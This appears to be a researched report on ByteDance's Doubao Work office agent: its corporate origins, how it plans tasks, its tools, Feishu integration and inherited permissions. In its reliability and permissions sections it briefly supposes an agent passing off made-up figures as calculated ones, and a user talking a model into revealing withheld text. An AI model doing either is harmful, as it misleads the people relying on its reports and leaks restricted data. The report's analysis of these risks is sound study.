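# Doubao Work: ByteDance's office agent and its integration with Feishu

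## What Doubao Work is and how ByteDance came to make it

Doubao Work (豆包工作) is an AI agent for office tasks from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance released it on 25 August 2026 as a desktop program for people whose jobs consist largely of writing reports, filling in spreadsheets and preparing meetings. Anyone can download it, but it has most to offer companies that already run on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace platform for chat, documents, meetings, calendars and approvals. (Feishu's overseas counterpart is Lark, and some English-language reports use that name for both.)

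ByteDance describes Doubao Work as an agent, meaning software that starts from a goal, plans the steps, uses software tools to carry them out and adjusts to the results. A chatbot only answers messages, so the user still has to move the answer into a document, look up whatever is missing and send the result to whoever wanted it. In the announcement on Doubao's official WeChat account, relayed by 第一财经 (Yicai) in *字节跳动发布豆包工作 与飞书打通构建企业级Agent* (2026), the company says that the product breaks tasks down by itself, calls tools and keeps complex workflows moving. It can write and edit documents, spreadsheets and slides, and with the user's permission it can operate a browser or the whole computer. Doubao Work also opens inside the desktop version of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, so the boundary between the agent and the chatbot is not sharp.

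Doubao is older and far better known than Doubao Work. It is a consumer assistant, free for most uses, and ByteDance gives the same name to the family of models behind it. Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026) cites figures from the data firm QuestMobile showing that Doubao had 382.3 million monthly active users in June 2026, against 167.2 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. ByteDance could offer an office product to that audience. However, the monthly count includes people who asked a single question unrelated to work, so it measures reach and is weak evidence of demand for office software.

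Daily figures are less reliable. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* reports that Doubao peaked at 145 million daily users around the Lunar New Year in February and that traffic then faded. In *字节AI业务大调整*, the journalist Zhao Zikun (赵子坤, 2026) puts the number above 200 million after the same holiday. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither article gives a source for its count.

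Feishu gives Doubao Work information about how a company works. A company that does its daily business there accumulates chats, documents, meeting notes, calendar entries and a record of who works with whom. ByteDance refers to this information as "enterprise context" in everything it publishes about the product. Once a user logs in with a Feishu account, Doubao Work may draw on whatever that user is already allowed to see. If an employee types "prepare the notes for Thursday's review", for example, an agent with access to the employee's calendar and chats can look up which review is meant, who will attend and what the group decided last time, while an ordinary agent has to ask or guess. Long Yue (龙玥), in *字节加入企业办公Agent大战*, identifies this access as the key difference from other agent tools. Long's remark is not an independent finding, because ByteDance's launch text, which Yang Liang (杨亮,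 2026) reproduces almost whole in *豆包工作正式发布*, makes the same point in nearly the same words.

### The predecessors

Several ByteDance teams had been building towards this, and Feishu's work was the closest to the final product. In September 2025 Feishu released Aily, which it then described as a platform on which organisations could develop agents. On 19 March 2026 it turned Aily into a personal work agent that ordinary employees could switch on with one click. Ren (2026) reports in *ByteDance's Feishu Updates OpenClaw-Style AI Agent* that the new Aily handled daily reports, message tracking and data reporting, and accumulated a memory of the user's business and preferences. Feishu said that Aily's permissions matched the user's own and that sensitive operations needed manual confirmation. Xie Xin, Feishu's chief executive, wanted everyone to have an intelligent work partner within the year.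 Much of what ByteDance would present in August as distinctive about Doubao Work was therefore already available in March, under another name and only to Feishu customers.

The timing was due to OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that had become hugely popular in China that winter. People were running it through their chat apps. CnTechPost's *ByteDance expands AI push with Feishu's answer to OpenClaw* cites data from the OpenClaw-China community in which Feishu made up 65.2% of the messaging tools that Chinese users had connected to OpenClaw. If that figure is roughly right, Feishu's users were already using someone else's agent in Feishu, which gave ByteDance a clear motive to supply its own.

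Doubao was a consumer chatbot before it moved into office work. On 24 June ByteDance began selling a paid edition and added an "office task mode", in which Doubao plans and carries out a job instead of only answering. The Beijing News (新京报), in *豆包专业版上线* (2026), reported that subscribers got this mode with the stronger Doubao 2.1 Pro model, while free users got a limited allowance with the 2.1 Turbo model. ByteDance did not start charging for existing free functions. According to Zhao Zikun, the paid edition already had some Feishu functions built in.

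TRAE began as a coding tool. It is an integrated development environment, a program in which developers write, run and repair code, with an AI model built in. ByteDance first released it on 20 January 2025 for Apple computers, with free access to American models, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Trae AI Coding Tool for Developers*. A Chinese version with Doubao and DeepSeek models followed on 3 March 2025. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Trae AI IDE in China with Doubao-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek models* (2025) describes its "builder mode", in which a developer describes an application in plain language and the tool creates it. It is a small step from this to having the tool write a report from a description. By the summer of 2026 ByteDance had an office agent called TRAE Work, which let users choose among models from ByteDance and its competitors.

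ByteDance also had Coze (扣子), a platform for people who wanted to build their own agent for a particular purpose rather than use a ready-made one such as Doubao or Aily.

In July 2026, an office worker in China could get an AI agent from ByteDance through Doubao, Feishu or TRAE, which had separate accounts and did not share data. Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *吞并飞书，豆包成“豆办”* (2026), an analysis by the business publication Zimubang, says that ByteDance probably could not have told people which one to choose.

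### The reorganisation and the launch

ByteDance started to clear this up on 30 July, when it announced in an internal email that the Feishu and Doubao product teams would merge into a new Doubao team under Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao. Xie Xin now reports to Zhao Qi. Feishu's marketing, sales and customer service staff moved to a new unit in Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The unit, called Creativity Service Platform, is run by Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai, and sells both office software and access to ByteDance's models. DoNews' *字节跳动To B战略升级* has the fullest version of the announcement, including the assurance that Feishu's existing products and services would stay the same. Zhao Zikun calls the reorganisation the largest change to ByteDance's business-customer operations since the company organised itself into business units in 2021.

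In that announcement, ByteDance also disclosed that some Feishu customers were already testing a "Doubao Enterprise Edition". Feishu's product team had been deeply involved in developing it, and it worked directly with Feishu's documents, spreadsheets, meetings and group chats. When Doubao Work came out less than four weeks later, customers opened it from the same place in Feishu where they had opened Doubao Enterprise Edition, so the new brand took over from a product that companies had been using for at least some weeks.

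TRAE and Coze followed on 24 August, the day before the launch, when news came out that ByteDance was moving both teams into Doubao. The products did not all meet the same fate. eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, separates them:

- TRAE's development environment and its command-line tool (a version that programmers run by typing commands) continue as coding products, under the Doubao brand.
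- The capabilities of TRAE Work and Coze go into ByteDance's products for the workplace.

It is unclear from this how much of TRAE Work's or Coze's software ended up in Doubao Work, because "capabilities" is a loose word and the announcement only stated an intention to integrate the two products. Aily's position is even less clear. The promise that Feishu's products would remain unchanged presumably covered Aily, but Doubao Work does much the same job.

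On 25 August ByteDance released Doubao Work, with a month's free subscription for anyone who downloaded it or updated Doubao on a computer. ByteDance put the agent into Feishu and also released it as a separate application, which Zhao Zikun's reading of the July merger had ruled out. Zhao had written that ByteDance had decided against an "office version of Doubao" and would make AI a native part of Feishu, because workers did not need yet another application.

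Until then, the agent worked for one person at a time. On 15 September ByteDance introduced Doubao Work Partner, a second kind of agent, which a whole team shares and which has its own identity in Feishu. On 3 December the company renamed it the AI coworker and opened it to all enterprise customers, ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) reports in *豆包工作推出“AI同事”* (2026).

### Why ByteDance merged its office products

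ByteDance told Caixin that the consolidation would help it coordinate product and technical resources while existing users kept their rights and services. The July announcement adds that the company was giving higher priority to selling AI to businesses. Both statements are surely true, but the first would apply to almost any merger of two teams. More specific explanations come from the business press, which mixes reported facts with the writers' own inferences.

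Zimubang's explanation is that ByteDance's products and sales teams overlapped. Doubao was good for light tasks but didn't let colleagues work together, while Feishu was already used inside companies but locked users into its own system. Feishu's salespeople sold office subscriptions, Volcano Engine's sold cloud services and models, and Doubao had hardly any business sales, so a single customer might hear from several ByteDance departments. The existence of these parallel products and sales teams is documented, but Zimubang infers that they annoyed customers and limited the size of contracts, and its article quotes no customer. Still, its explanation of the July changes seems sound, since they put one person in charge of the products and another in charge of sales.

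The first reason Yicai Global gives is financial. In the mobile internet era, companies could attract users with giveaways and recover the cost through advertising, because each additional user cost almost nothing to serve. Every exchange with a large AI model uses computing power, so free users are more expensive to serve. ByteDance had just paid for an exclusive partnership with the Spring Festival Gala, China's most-watched television show, and according to Yicai Global, the internet companies that spent heavily over that holiday kept fewer new users than they had hoped. Office customers are more likely to pay. The argument is reasonable, but the article's hard figures are for Tencent, where five new AI products accounted for a gap of 8.8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) in operating profit in the first quarter of 2026. The evidence for ByteDance is second-hand: Zhao Zikun cites press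 reports that its net profit fell by more than 70% in 2025, mainly because of AI spending, and remarks from unnamed people in the industry about pressure inside the company from computing costs.

Feishu, meanwhile, was bringing in revenue. Zhao Zikun cites a report in the magazine *Caijing* that Feishu's annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions projected over a year) passed 3 billion yuan in 2025, roughly $450 million, and that in the second quarter of 2026 it was more than double the level of a year earlier. ByteDance says that over nine in ten of Feishu's new customers in that quarter also bought its AI products. Feishu had paying customers to add to Doubao's users, and Zhao Zikun reads the merger as an attempt to sell Doubao's technology through Feishu's sales channel.

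A related but less discussed motive is to increase sales of ByteDance's models, which it charges for by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Zimubang says agents use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as ordinary chat. That would be a heavy expense for a free chatbot, but it brings in revenue when business customers pay for what they use. DoNews reports that by July, ByteDance's model business was earning at a rate of $4 billion a year. Zimubang gives the same figure in almost the same words, and neither article names a source, which suggests the figure came from a company briefing.

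Writers disagree about how urgent this was for ByteDance. Caixin describes the launch as part of a contest among China's largest internet companies to make agents the new gateway to office work. Zhao Zikun goes further, arguing that ByteDance could not wait. Tencent and Alibaba had already merged their own office agents. In June, by the research firm Analysys's count, Tencent's WorkBuddy drew 20.97 million desktop visits, against 12.79 million for the Chinese version of TRAE, a coding tool that was ByteDance's best-placed product in the ranking of office agents. Zimubang saw ByteDance as much less hurried. The company's leaders had made no public statement about the merger, and Zimubang thought they treated office AI as an add-on to ByteDance's models, while Alibaba and Tencent treated it as a project for top management. Zhao's and Zimubang's articles both appeared on 30 July. Over the next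 four weeks, ByteDance folded in two more teams and launched a new brand, which fits Zhao's reading better but does not show how much the founders cared.

Long Yue suggests data as another possible motive, because records of how people do their work become more valuable as models use up the public text available for training, and an office agent handles many such records. This point is about the industry as a whole. ByteDance has not given it as a reason, and Long does not report that the company trains its models on customers' work.

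It is unclear whether businesses will pay for Doubao Work. Yicai Global quotes Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the enterprise AI supplier AInnovation, who doubted before Doubao Work came out that the American pattern would carry over to China. American companies already pay for large amounts of office software, and an agent there takes over the work of operating it. Chinese companies never fully got into the habit of paying for such software. Zhang also thinks that AI creates real value only when a supplier fits it deeply into a company's particular processes, which is the kind of work AInnovation sells.

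## How the agent carries out a task for one user

Suppose a sales manager has third-quarter spreadsheets from three regions and needs a report and slides by Monday. Doubao Work opens with the question "What work is there to deal with today?", as Beijing Business Today (北京商报, 2026) describes in *“豆包工作”上场*. The manager attaches the three files and types something like "compare the regions, explain the biggest changes, and make a two-page report and eight slides". This hypothetical task requires only functions that ByteDance has announced.

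### From a goal to a plan

The agent starts by splitting the goal into tasks, so the manager doesn't have to list them. For the sales report, a sensible split would be to open the files, work out what each column means, put the regions into one format, calculate totals and changes, look for explanations, write the report, build the slides and check that the report and slides agree.

ByteDance's announcements describe this behaviour but not the design behind it, such as whether the agent plans the whole task first or chooses one step at a time, or what it does when a step fails. Most agents run in a loop. The software sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model outputs the next action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Doubao Work very likely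 does something similar, but this is an inference from other agents.

Some outside evidence for this comes from Caoliao (草料), a Chinese company whose customers use QR codes and forms to record things like equipment inspections. According to its set-up guide, *Use Caoliao MCP in Doubao Work*, when a user asks for an inspection report, the agent first finds out which forms and metrics the organisation has, then fetches and analyses the data step by step. A fixed script could not easily do this, because every organisation designs its own forms.

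The agent needs the same flexibility with the sales files. One region might enter refunds as negative sales while another keeps them on a separate sheet. The agent can only discover this after opening the files, and it then has to change its next steps.

### Tools, Skills and connectors

Language models are unreliable at adding up long columns of numbers without tools, so agents usually have the model write a short program or spreadsheet formula and let ordinary software calculate the sum. ByteDance has not published how Doubao Work handles arithmetic, but it probably works the same way.

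Users can extend the basic tools with Skills and connectors. A Skill is a saved set of instructions and tools for one kind of task, which the agent loads when needed. A Skill for quarterly reports might specify which comparisons to make and how to lay out the charts. A connector links the agent to another business system. If the regional figures are in a sales database, a connector lets the agent query them there, so the manager doesn't have to export spreadsheets.

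Adding a connector takes a few minutes, judging by Caoliao's instructions. The user pastes a short block of configuration text into the chat, and the agent installs the connector. If that fails, the user can fill in a form with a name and a web address. The user then signs in to Caoliao in a browser and grants access. The configuration follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to other software, so Caoliao could offer a connector even though ByteDance's built-in list doesn't include it. Caoliao's connector can only read data, though other connectors may also change it.

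The agent does not always choose the right tool. Caoliao advises users to name its connector in every new conversation to reduce the chance that Doubao Work picks another tool or answers from memory. Answering from memory is the more worrying mistake, because a made-up growth rate looks the same on a slide as a calculated one, and the manager may have no reason to doubt it. Caoliao suggests asking the agent to list the records behind any number that looks wrong, but this does not help with made-up numbers that look plausible.

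### Making the files and correcting them

Doubao Work can produce the manager's report and slides, as well as spreadsheets, images, videos, web pages and small applications. ByteDance claims this range is among the widest of any comparable product, but offers no comparison to support it.

ByteDance gave more detail about applications, the least familiar item on that list, in June, when it introduced Doubao's office task mode, the forerunner of Doubao Work. According to Long Yue's *豆包正式推出收费版*, that mode could create, edit and publish a web application with its own database and access controls. ByteDance's examples included data dashboards, project boards, event registration systems and customer feedback tools. The sales manager could ask for a dashboard and send colleagues a link to it. This would be more useful than a slide deck if the figures changed every week, but someone would have to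 maintain it.

The June mode also offered scheduled tasks. Caoliao suggests asking Doubao Work to refresh a report every Monday at 9 a.m., but notes that the available publishing and scheduling functions depend on Doubao Work.

The first version will usually need changes. In Doubao Work, the user draws a box around part of a document, table, slide deck or web page, and the agent changes only that part, whereas a chatbot given a description of the problem often rewrites the whole thing. ByteDance says that this uses less computing power and takes less time. It mentions less often that this also protects work that was already right. Regenerating eight slides to fix one chart could introduce errors into the other seven. But if the chart is wrong because the agent misread the refunds, the same mistake is probably in the report and on other slides, and correcting the selected chart won't fix it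 there.

### Working on a computer

If some of the manager's material is in a program that has no connector, Doubao Work can operate the program through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. The user has to authorise this first. ByteDance's examples are processing data in specialist software, collecting information from websites, filling in forms and comparing documents.

A launch-day brief on the financial site 中财网 (CFi.CN) describes the function as vision-based, meaning the model uses an image of the screen to work out where to click. In principle this works with any program, because it doesn't require the software maker's cooperation. But it is slower and more error-prone than a connector, because the agent has to find the right button at each step and may run into a pop-up window or a changed layout.

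Sources differ on whether the agent works on the user's own desktop or a separate one. Zheng Shijing (郑施婧), in the column *豆包工作跳入AI办公“深水区”，是新插件还是新同事？* (2026), writes that on Windows the agent works in a sandbox, isolated from the user's desktop. The user can do other work while watching the agent, and can pause it, take over or roll back its actions. eWeek, citing Bloomberg, also refers to virtual desktops. But according to the launch text that Yang Liang reproduces, the agent operates the user's browser and computer directly. The June mode certainly worked on local files. In Long Yue's test, it sorted material in a folder on the computer, found the text for a given date in a document and scheduled it as a post on the social network Weibo. Doubao Work may well offer both arrangements.

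An agent in a sandbox can do little damage to the manager's computer, but it also can't use programs and logged-in accounts that exist only outside the sandbox. Rolling back can restore an earlier version of a spreadsheet, but it can't undo an email in which the agent has already sent the wrong figures to the sales director.

People may switch off their computers before a long task is finished, so ByteDance offers a cloud computer, a machine in its data centres where the agent can continue working. Zheng gives the examples of data collection that takes hours and monitoring of competitors that takes days. For the sales report, the manager could start the job on Friday afternoon, shut the laptop and find the files on Monday. The three spreadsheets would have to be transferred from the laptop to the cloud machine. The launch text doesn't explain how ByteDance moves such files or how long it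 keeps them.

Users can also control their computer from a phone. According to Zheng, a user can check progress and add instructions from the phone while the agent is working on the cloud computer. If the manager remembers on the train that the board wants figures in dollars, the manager can tell the agent right away instead of waiting for it to finish and starting again.

### Squads and workbenches

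For larger jobs, the user can put several specialised agents into a "squad". In ByteDance's example, which is close to the manager's task, a data agent, a research agent and a design agent produce a data report together. For the manager, the data agent would calculate the regional changes, the research agent would look for causes such as a competitor's price cut, and the design agent would make the slides.

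ByteDance has not published how these agents differ. They may well be the same model with different instructions and tools, since Doubao Work ran only on Doubao models when squads came out. Dividing the work could still help, because each agent has less to keep track of and the agents may be able to work at the same time. But each handover can introduce mistakes, because the design agent has to rely on what the data agent passes on. If "net of refunds" is lost from a column label in the handover, the slides will be wrong even though each agent did its own part properly.

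On 16 November 2026 ByteDance added the first 21 workbenches, each of which prepares the agent for a particular profession. Bi Weihao (毕伟豪, 2026), in *字节一口气端出21种“小豆包”*, likens each workbench to an agent application for one field, because ByteDance has already chosen the Skills, tools and plug-ins that the user would otherwise have to assemble.

The Beijing News (新京报), drawing on ByteDance's own description, reports what several of them contain:

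- The finance workbench has ready-made tasks for interpreting company announcements, analysing results, writing market briefings and researching companies. It connects to data services such as Wind (万得) and Tonghuashun (同花顺), but the user needs an account with them and has to authorise access.
- The doctors' workbench is for office work and research. It helps to find clinical guidelines, search and interpret medical papers, and prepare material for patients. ByteDance presents it as a source of references for professional judgement.
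- The teachers' workbench turns a topic, a textbook and some requirements into a lesson plan and slides. It can also turn an exercise into an interactive experiment in which pupils drag objects and change values.
- In the design workbench, the agent opens a canvas on which the user can compare versions and extend one idea into a series of posters or packaging.

Users can also build their own workbench by naming it, choosing Skills and plug-ins, and writing down their requirements and preferences. They can then share it with others. This is probably the most useful feature for the sales manager, who has to produce the same report every quarter and could enter the refund rule, preferred chart style and report length once. Neither Bi nor The Beijing News reports that ByteDance trained separate models for the workbenches, so the finance version probably has better materials and instructions than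 the ordinary agent but the same reasoning ability.

### The models behind it

A language model interprets the user's request and chooses the agent's actions. Doubao Work launched with two models, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and the lighter Turbo, which ByteDance had released on 23 June 2026. In the announcement, given in Yang Liang's *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (2026), ByteDance says that they reliably complete multi-step office tasks, including project planning, file handling and tool calls. It also reports that 2.1 Pro got the highest score on GDPval, a benchmark that rates the quality and economic value of models' work on realistic job tasks. In the part about programming, ByteDance says that the models can verify their own results, but it doesn't specifically claim this for reports or slides.

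At launch, users could use only ByteDance's own models. Zheng considered this a weakness because Tencent's WorkBuddy already let people switch between models from several suppliers. ByteDance added outside models within about two months. Business customers got them before other users, according to Caijing's website (财经网), and a headline in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) gives the date as 29 October.

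The rest followed on 12 November. *豆包工作接入Kimi、GLM、DeepSeek* (Lü Qian 吕倩, 2026) lists ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Lite and Pro, along with Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from other Chinese developers. The list is incomplete, since ByteDance spoke of "several" outside models. Lü doesn't mention Turbo, so what happened to it is unclear.

The user picks the model from a menu, which shows a multiplier for how quickly each model uses up the user's allowance. The manager could choose a light model to put the three spreadsheets into one format and a stronger one to explain why sales fell in the north. This is a reasonable way to save money, but the office worker has to judge in advance how hard each part of a task is. Long Yue wrote at the launch that choosing the right model for each task would be the next important problem for office agents, and in Doubao Work the user makes at least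 part of that choice.

### Why long tasks go wrong

The sales report could easily take 20 steps. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and mistakes in different steps are independent, it has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of getting all 20 right, so about one report in three would contain an error. The chance of getting every step right falls to 36% with 50 steps and 13% with 100. To get all 20 steps right 95% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of more than 99.7% on each.

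The 98% is an assumption, because ByteDance has not published a success rate per step. The rate also varies by step. Opening a file hardly ever fails, but the agent might often misjudge what an unlabelled column means. An early mistake is also worse than a late one. If the agent miscounts refunds in step 3, the whole report will be wrong even if every later step goes perfectly.

*SaaS-Bench* (May 2026) shows how large the gap between partial and complete success can be. It tests agents on professional tasks in real business software, which they have to operate through a browser. Each task has several checkpoints, such as a correct database entry or a document with the right content. The agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, but a task counts as resolved only if the agent passes all of them. In the results that Zheng cites, covering 106 tasks, the best model (Claude Opus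 4.7) had a checkpoint score of 43.9% but resolved four tasks (3.8%). Doubao 2.1 Pro resolved two (1.9%).

These figures don't measure Doubao Work. The benchmark ran every model in the same browser software and didn't let it read files or databases directly, whereas Doubao Work can use connectors and has its own document tools. The tested models are also older than the outside models ByteDance added in November. Zheng wrongly treats the checkpoint score as a success rate per step. Checkpoints describe the final result, and reaching one may take many actions. Still, completing two tasks out of 106 is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's claim that the model completes office tasks reliably.

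Checking can improve the odds a great deal. Suppose the agent examines the result of each step, notices 80% of its mistakes and tries again once when it finds one. If the second attempt is as good as the first, the success rate per step rises from 98% to about 99.6%:

0.98 + (0.02 × 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.9957

Over 20 steps, that gives 92% instead of 67%. The gain depends on how many mistakes the check catches and on whether the second attempt is independent of the first. A model that has misinterpreted a column will often make the same mistake again. The table shows some variations, all assuming the check never rejects correct work.

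| Arrangement | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
| --- | --- |
| No checking | 67% |
| The check catches half of mistakes, one retry | 81% |
| The check catches 80% of mistakes, one retry | 92% |
| The same, but only half of the retries succeed | 79% |
| No automatic check, but the user corrects every mistake after step 10 | 82% |

What the agent checks therefore matters more than whether it checks. It can confirm with near certainty that the three regional figures add up to the national total, because ordinary software can do that sum, but it can hardly confirm that a competitor's price cut caused the fall in the north. If the same model rereads its own explanation, it will tend to accept it.

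The user can provide a more independent check, and the last row of the table shows the effect of doing so once. If the manager reviews the combined spreadsheet halfway through and corrects every error, only the remaining ten steps can introduce new ones. With the 80% check as well, the chance of a correct result rises to 96%. Real managers miss some errors, though, and the agent saves less time the more often it asks.

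Requiring the manager's permission to operate the browser limits what the agent can do but doesn't correct the figures. A confirmation improves accuracy only if it shows the user something that could be wrong. The sample requests in Caoliao's guide are good examples. In them, the user tells the agent to look for names and phone numbers, explain who will be able to open the link, and wait for an answer before publishing a report. Before the agent schedules a report, the user has it repeat the time and the range of data. The user has to write these instructions. The manager could likewise ask to see the combined table, with a note on how each region treats refunds, before the agent starts writing the report.

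## How it uses Feishu data, and who may see and change what

Without Feishu, Doubao Work can use only what the user attaches, types or lets it open on the computer. Signing in with a Feishu account adds enterprise context. According to the launch text on Caijing's website, the agent can access everything in that context that the user is allowed to see, so the user doesn't have to pick out files first. The user may therefore not know in advance what the agent will read.

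### From a login to a shared document

To prepare the notes for Thursday's review in the earlier example, the agent would probably start with the calendar. It could then search for the group chat where the participants discuss the project, open the notes from the last review and follow links from the chat to other documents. The model writes the new notes from the text the agent finds. ByteDance's launch text lists all these kinds of material, but the order of the steps is a guess because the company has not published how the search works.

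Zhidx (智东西, 2026), in *飞书8.0全面拥抱Agent*, reports that in September the agent also gained access to Feishu Base, the platform's table-style database, and Feishu Minutes (妙记), which holds meeting recordings and transcripts. Conversations with the agent, and the files it makes, are available in both Doubao Work and Feishu. At the same event, ByteDance presented earphones, developed with the electronics company Anker Innovations, that record, summarise and translate meetings and work with both products. The agent could therefore also draw on conversations that previously went unrecorded.

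The finished notes go back into Feishu. Long Yue reports that ByteDance describes such results as company knowledge that colleagues can edit, share and reuse. *飞书与豆包工作首次协同亮相* (Jiemian News, 界面新闻, 2026) describes a loop in which a task starts in a Feishu meeting, chat or document, the agent does the work, and the team reviews and corrects the result in Feishu. The agent can then find these notes when it works on the next month's. If it recorded a decision incorrectly and nobody corrected it, it will also find that mistake, in a document that looks like an official record.

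Zhang Shuai (张帅, 2026) argues in *当Agent进入组织 飞书重新设计了一遍协同办公* that many tasks are hard to automate because information is scattered, departments define the same figure differently and nobody has recorded who is responsible for what. Employees get round this by experience, because they know that the finance team abandoned the March version of the plan, or whom to ask. Zhang expects companies that introduce agents to end up reorganising their data and procedures. The article gives no case of this, but the argument is convincing, because an agent that can open three documents called "Q3 plan" still has to work out which one to use.

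### What Feishu 8.0 opened to agents

ByteDance designed Feishu for people reading screens and clicking buttons, but version 8.0, released on 15 September, made far more of the platform available to software. Wu Li (吴丽, 2026) reports in *飞书 CEO 谢欣：飞书与豆包工作是 AI 时代的最优解* that agents can now write documents, work in Feishu Base, arrange calendar entries and to-do items, take part in meetings, consult the cloud drive and start approval processes. Users can search for an agent by name and add it to a group chat, where several agents can work together. Caijing's website printed much of this in the same words on the same day in *与豆包工作原生融合，飞书发布 8.0 版* (2026), so the two articles amount to one source, ByteDance's press release.

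Jiemian lists several ways for agents to reach these functions, including the Model Context Protocol that connectors use. ByteDance put the most emphasis on Feishu's command-line interface (CLI), a program that takes typed commands instead of clicks. Language models produce text, so typing a command to create a document in a certain folder suits them better than finding a button on a screen. According to a Zhidx report on the presentation by Feishu's chief executive, Xie Xin, the CLI now covers 767 functions, up from 247. Calls to it succeed 95% of the time, up from 78%, and run 39% faster.

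Like mistakes in a task's steps, failed calls become more likely as the task gets longer. In a task that needs ten calls, the chance that all ten succeed on the first attempt would be about 8% at the old rate (0.78^10) and about 60% at the new one. With one retry per call, the chances rise to about 61% and 97.5%. But Feishu has not published which calls it tested or how it defined success, so a command that invites the wrong person to a meeting may well count as a successful call.

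Feishu 8.0 is also open to other companies' agents. ByteDance argues that Doubao Work is the better choice because it shares Feishu's account system, can draw on fuller context and is available throughout Feishu. Zhang points out that these two aims conflict, since Feishu has to be open to attract outside agents, while ByteDance gains more if customers take the whole package. ByteDance doesn't specify in the release what context outside agents lack.

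### Inherited permissions

The basic rule in Feishu is that an agent has the same permissions as the person using it, so it can't see anything that person can't see.

ByteDance says that Doubao Work uses the Feishu user's identity and permissions when it accesses data and performs operations. This suggests that Feishu checks the user's identity and withholds restricted text from the model, although ByteDance has not published the technical details. Withholding the text is much safer than only instructing the model not to reveal it, because a persistent user could perhaps talk the model into revealing text it has received.

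The rule also covers actions, where it is less reassuring. In *豆包开始卖AI同事*, a commentary carried by ifeng Tech, Houxue Business (厚雪商业, 2026) objects that an AI able to read a file should not automatically have the right to change it, and that drawing up a purchase order is different from approving one. Inherited permissions make these distinctions only if the company already makes them for its staff. If a purchasing manager can read, edit and approve orders, the rule alone lets the manager's agent do all three.

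Companies set those permissions with people in mind. They may let an employee delete 500 documents because they trust the employee not to misuse that access, and because deleting them by hand would take long enough for someone to notice. An agent that misunderstood "tidy up the folder" could delete them in minutes. The usual safeguard is to require confirmation before any action that is hard to undo, as Feishu described for Aily. For Doubao Work, ByteDance mentions the user's authorisation in its launch and September texts but lists no actions inside Feishu that need a separate confirmation.

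Inherited permissions also apply only to Feishu. The agent can reach data by other routes, with other limits:

| Route | What limits the agent |
| --- | --- |
| Feishu's own functions | The user's permissions in Feishu |
| A connector to another business system | The access that the user grants when signing in, and what the connector can do (Caoliao's, for example, can only read) |
| The screen of the computer | What the open programs and logged-in accounts allow, once the user has authorised the agent to operate them |

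The last route is the loosest. If the agent operates a browser in which an employee is logged in to the payroll system, that system can't easily distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

The sources disagree about the permissions of the agent that a whole team shares. Hua Xin (华新, 2026) writes in *上班了！认识下新同事* that the agent's permissions always match the user's. ifanr (爱范儿, 2026), in *入职要老板审批，上班是个e 人，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了*, describes an agent with its own identity and permissions, independent of any employee's account.

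### A restricted budget

A hypothetical case illustrates the rule's limits. A company's finance department lets only twelve people see next year's budget because it includes a plan to close the Chengdu office. One of the twelve, a regional manager, asks Doubao Work for a one-page summary and has the agent save it in a project folder that sixty people can open.

If another project member had asked for the summary, Feishu would have withheld the budget, so the agent could have used only what that person may read. Inherited permissions prevent this kind of leak well, even when the colleague doesn't know the budget exists and only asks about next year's plans.

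The manager passes both checks, being allowed to read the budget and to add files to the folder. But neither check compares the twelve people who may read the budget with the sixty who may read the folder. The summary is a new document, and in an ordinary sharing system, who may read it depends on where the manager puts it and whom the manager shares it with. The restrictions on the budget don't apply to its contents in another file unless someone builds a mechanism for that.

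Once the page is in the folder, the sixty people's agents can find it too. An employee in Chengdu who asks "what is planned for our office next year?" may get the answer from the summary, even though the agent respects every permission. Before agents, a misplaced file could go unread for months. An agent searches everything its user may open, which makes misplaced files much easier to find, including those misplaced long before the company bought Doubao Work.

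The manager could have made the same mistake by copying and pasting, but would at least have looked at the text first. The more likely accident is that the manager asks for "an update for the team on next year's plans" without mentioning the budget, and the agent finds the budget and uses it because it is the most relevant document. The manager may not realise that the update contains restricted information unless the agent lists its sources or the manager reads the page carefully.

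Feishu's secure labels could help. The help-centre article *Create secure labels and label policies* explains that administrators can create labels that sort documents by the level of protection they need, and policies that determine which members can use which labels. The article is older than Doubao Work and describes labels for documents in general. The leak would not happen if the agent copied the budget's label to the summary and that label prevented the folder's other readers from seeing the page. ByteDance's announcements about Doubao Work don't mention a function that copies labels this way.

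A strict rule that copied labels automatically would make a whole report confidential if one of the ten documents the agent consulted was confidential, even if the agent took only a date from it. Employees would soon look for ways around the rule. Sometimes a summary is also meant to give a wider group the part they are allowed to know, and software can't reliably decide which part that is. But it can show the manager a message before saving that the page draws on a document with, for example, twelve readers, and that sixty people will be able to open the page. Until ByteDance offers something like this, the manager can ask the agent to list its sources and the people who will have access, much as Caoliao's sample requests do before publishing a report.

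### Personal data, company data and training

ByteDance says that it keeps personal and company data separate. This matters more for Doubao Work than for most office software, because many employees already use Doubao for private questions. Presumably, private conversations don't appear in the company account and company documents don't appear in the private one, but ByteDance's announcements don't specify exactly how the data is divided. Separate accounts also don't help the agent distinguish personal from company files on a laptop used for both. For example, if the user lets the agent work in the downloads folder, it may find a payslip next to a sales report.

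Zhidx also reports from the September event that ByteDance does not use company data to train its models. The release text in Wu's article, otherwise the fullest account of the security features, doesn't contain this promise. There is no particular reason to doubt the promise, since ByteDance would risk losing its large customers by breaking it. Still, an assurance at a launch event is less binding than a contract, and a customer would want the contract to define "company data". The term might cover only the documents in Feishu, or also requests to the agent, its answers and employees' corrections to them. The corrections would be the most useful for training, because they show what a good result looks like. The promise also doesn't cover how long ByteDance keeps the data or which of its staff can read it.

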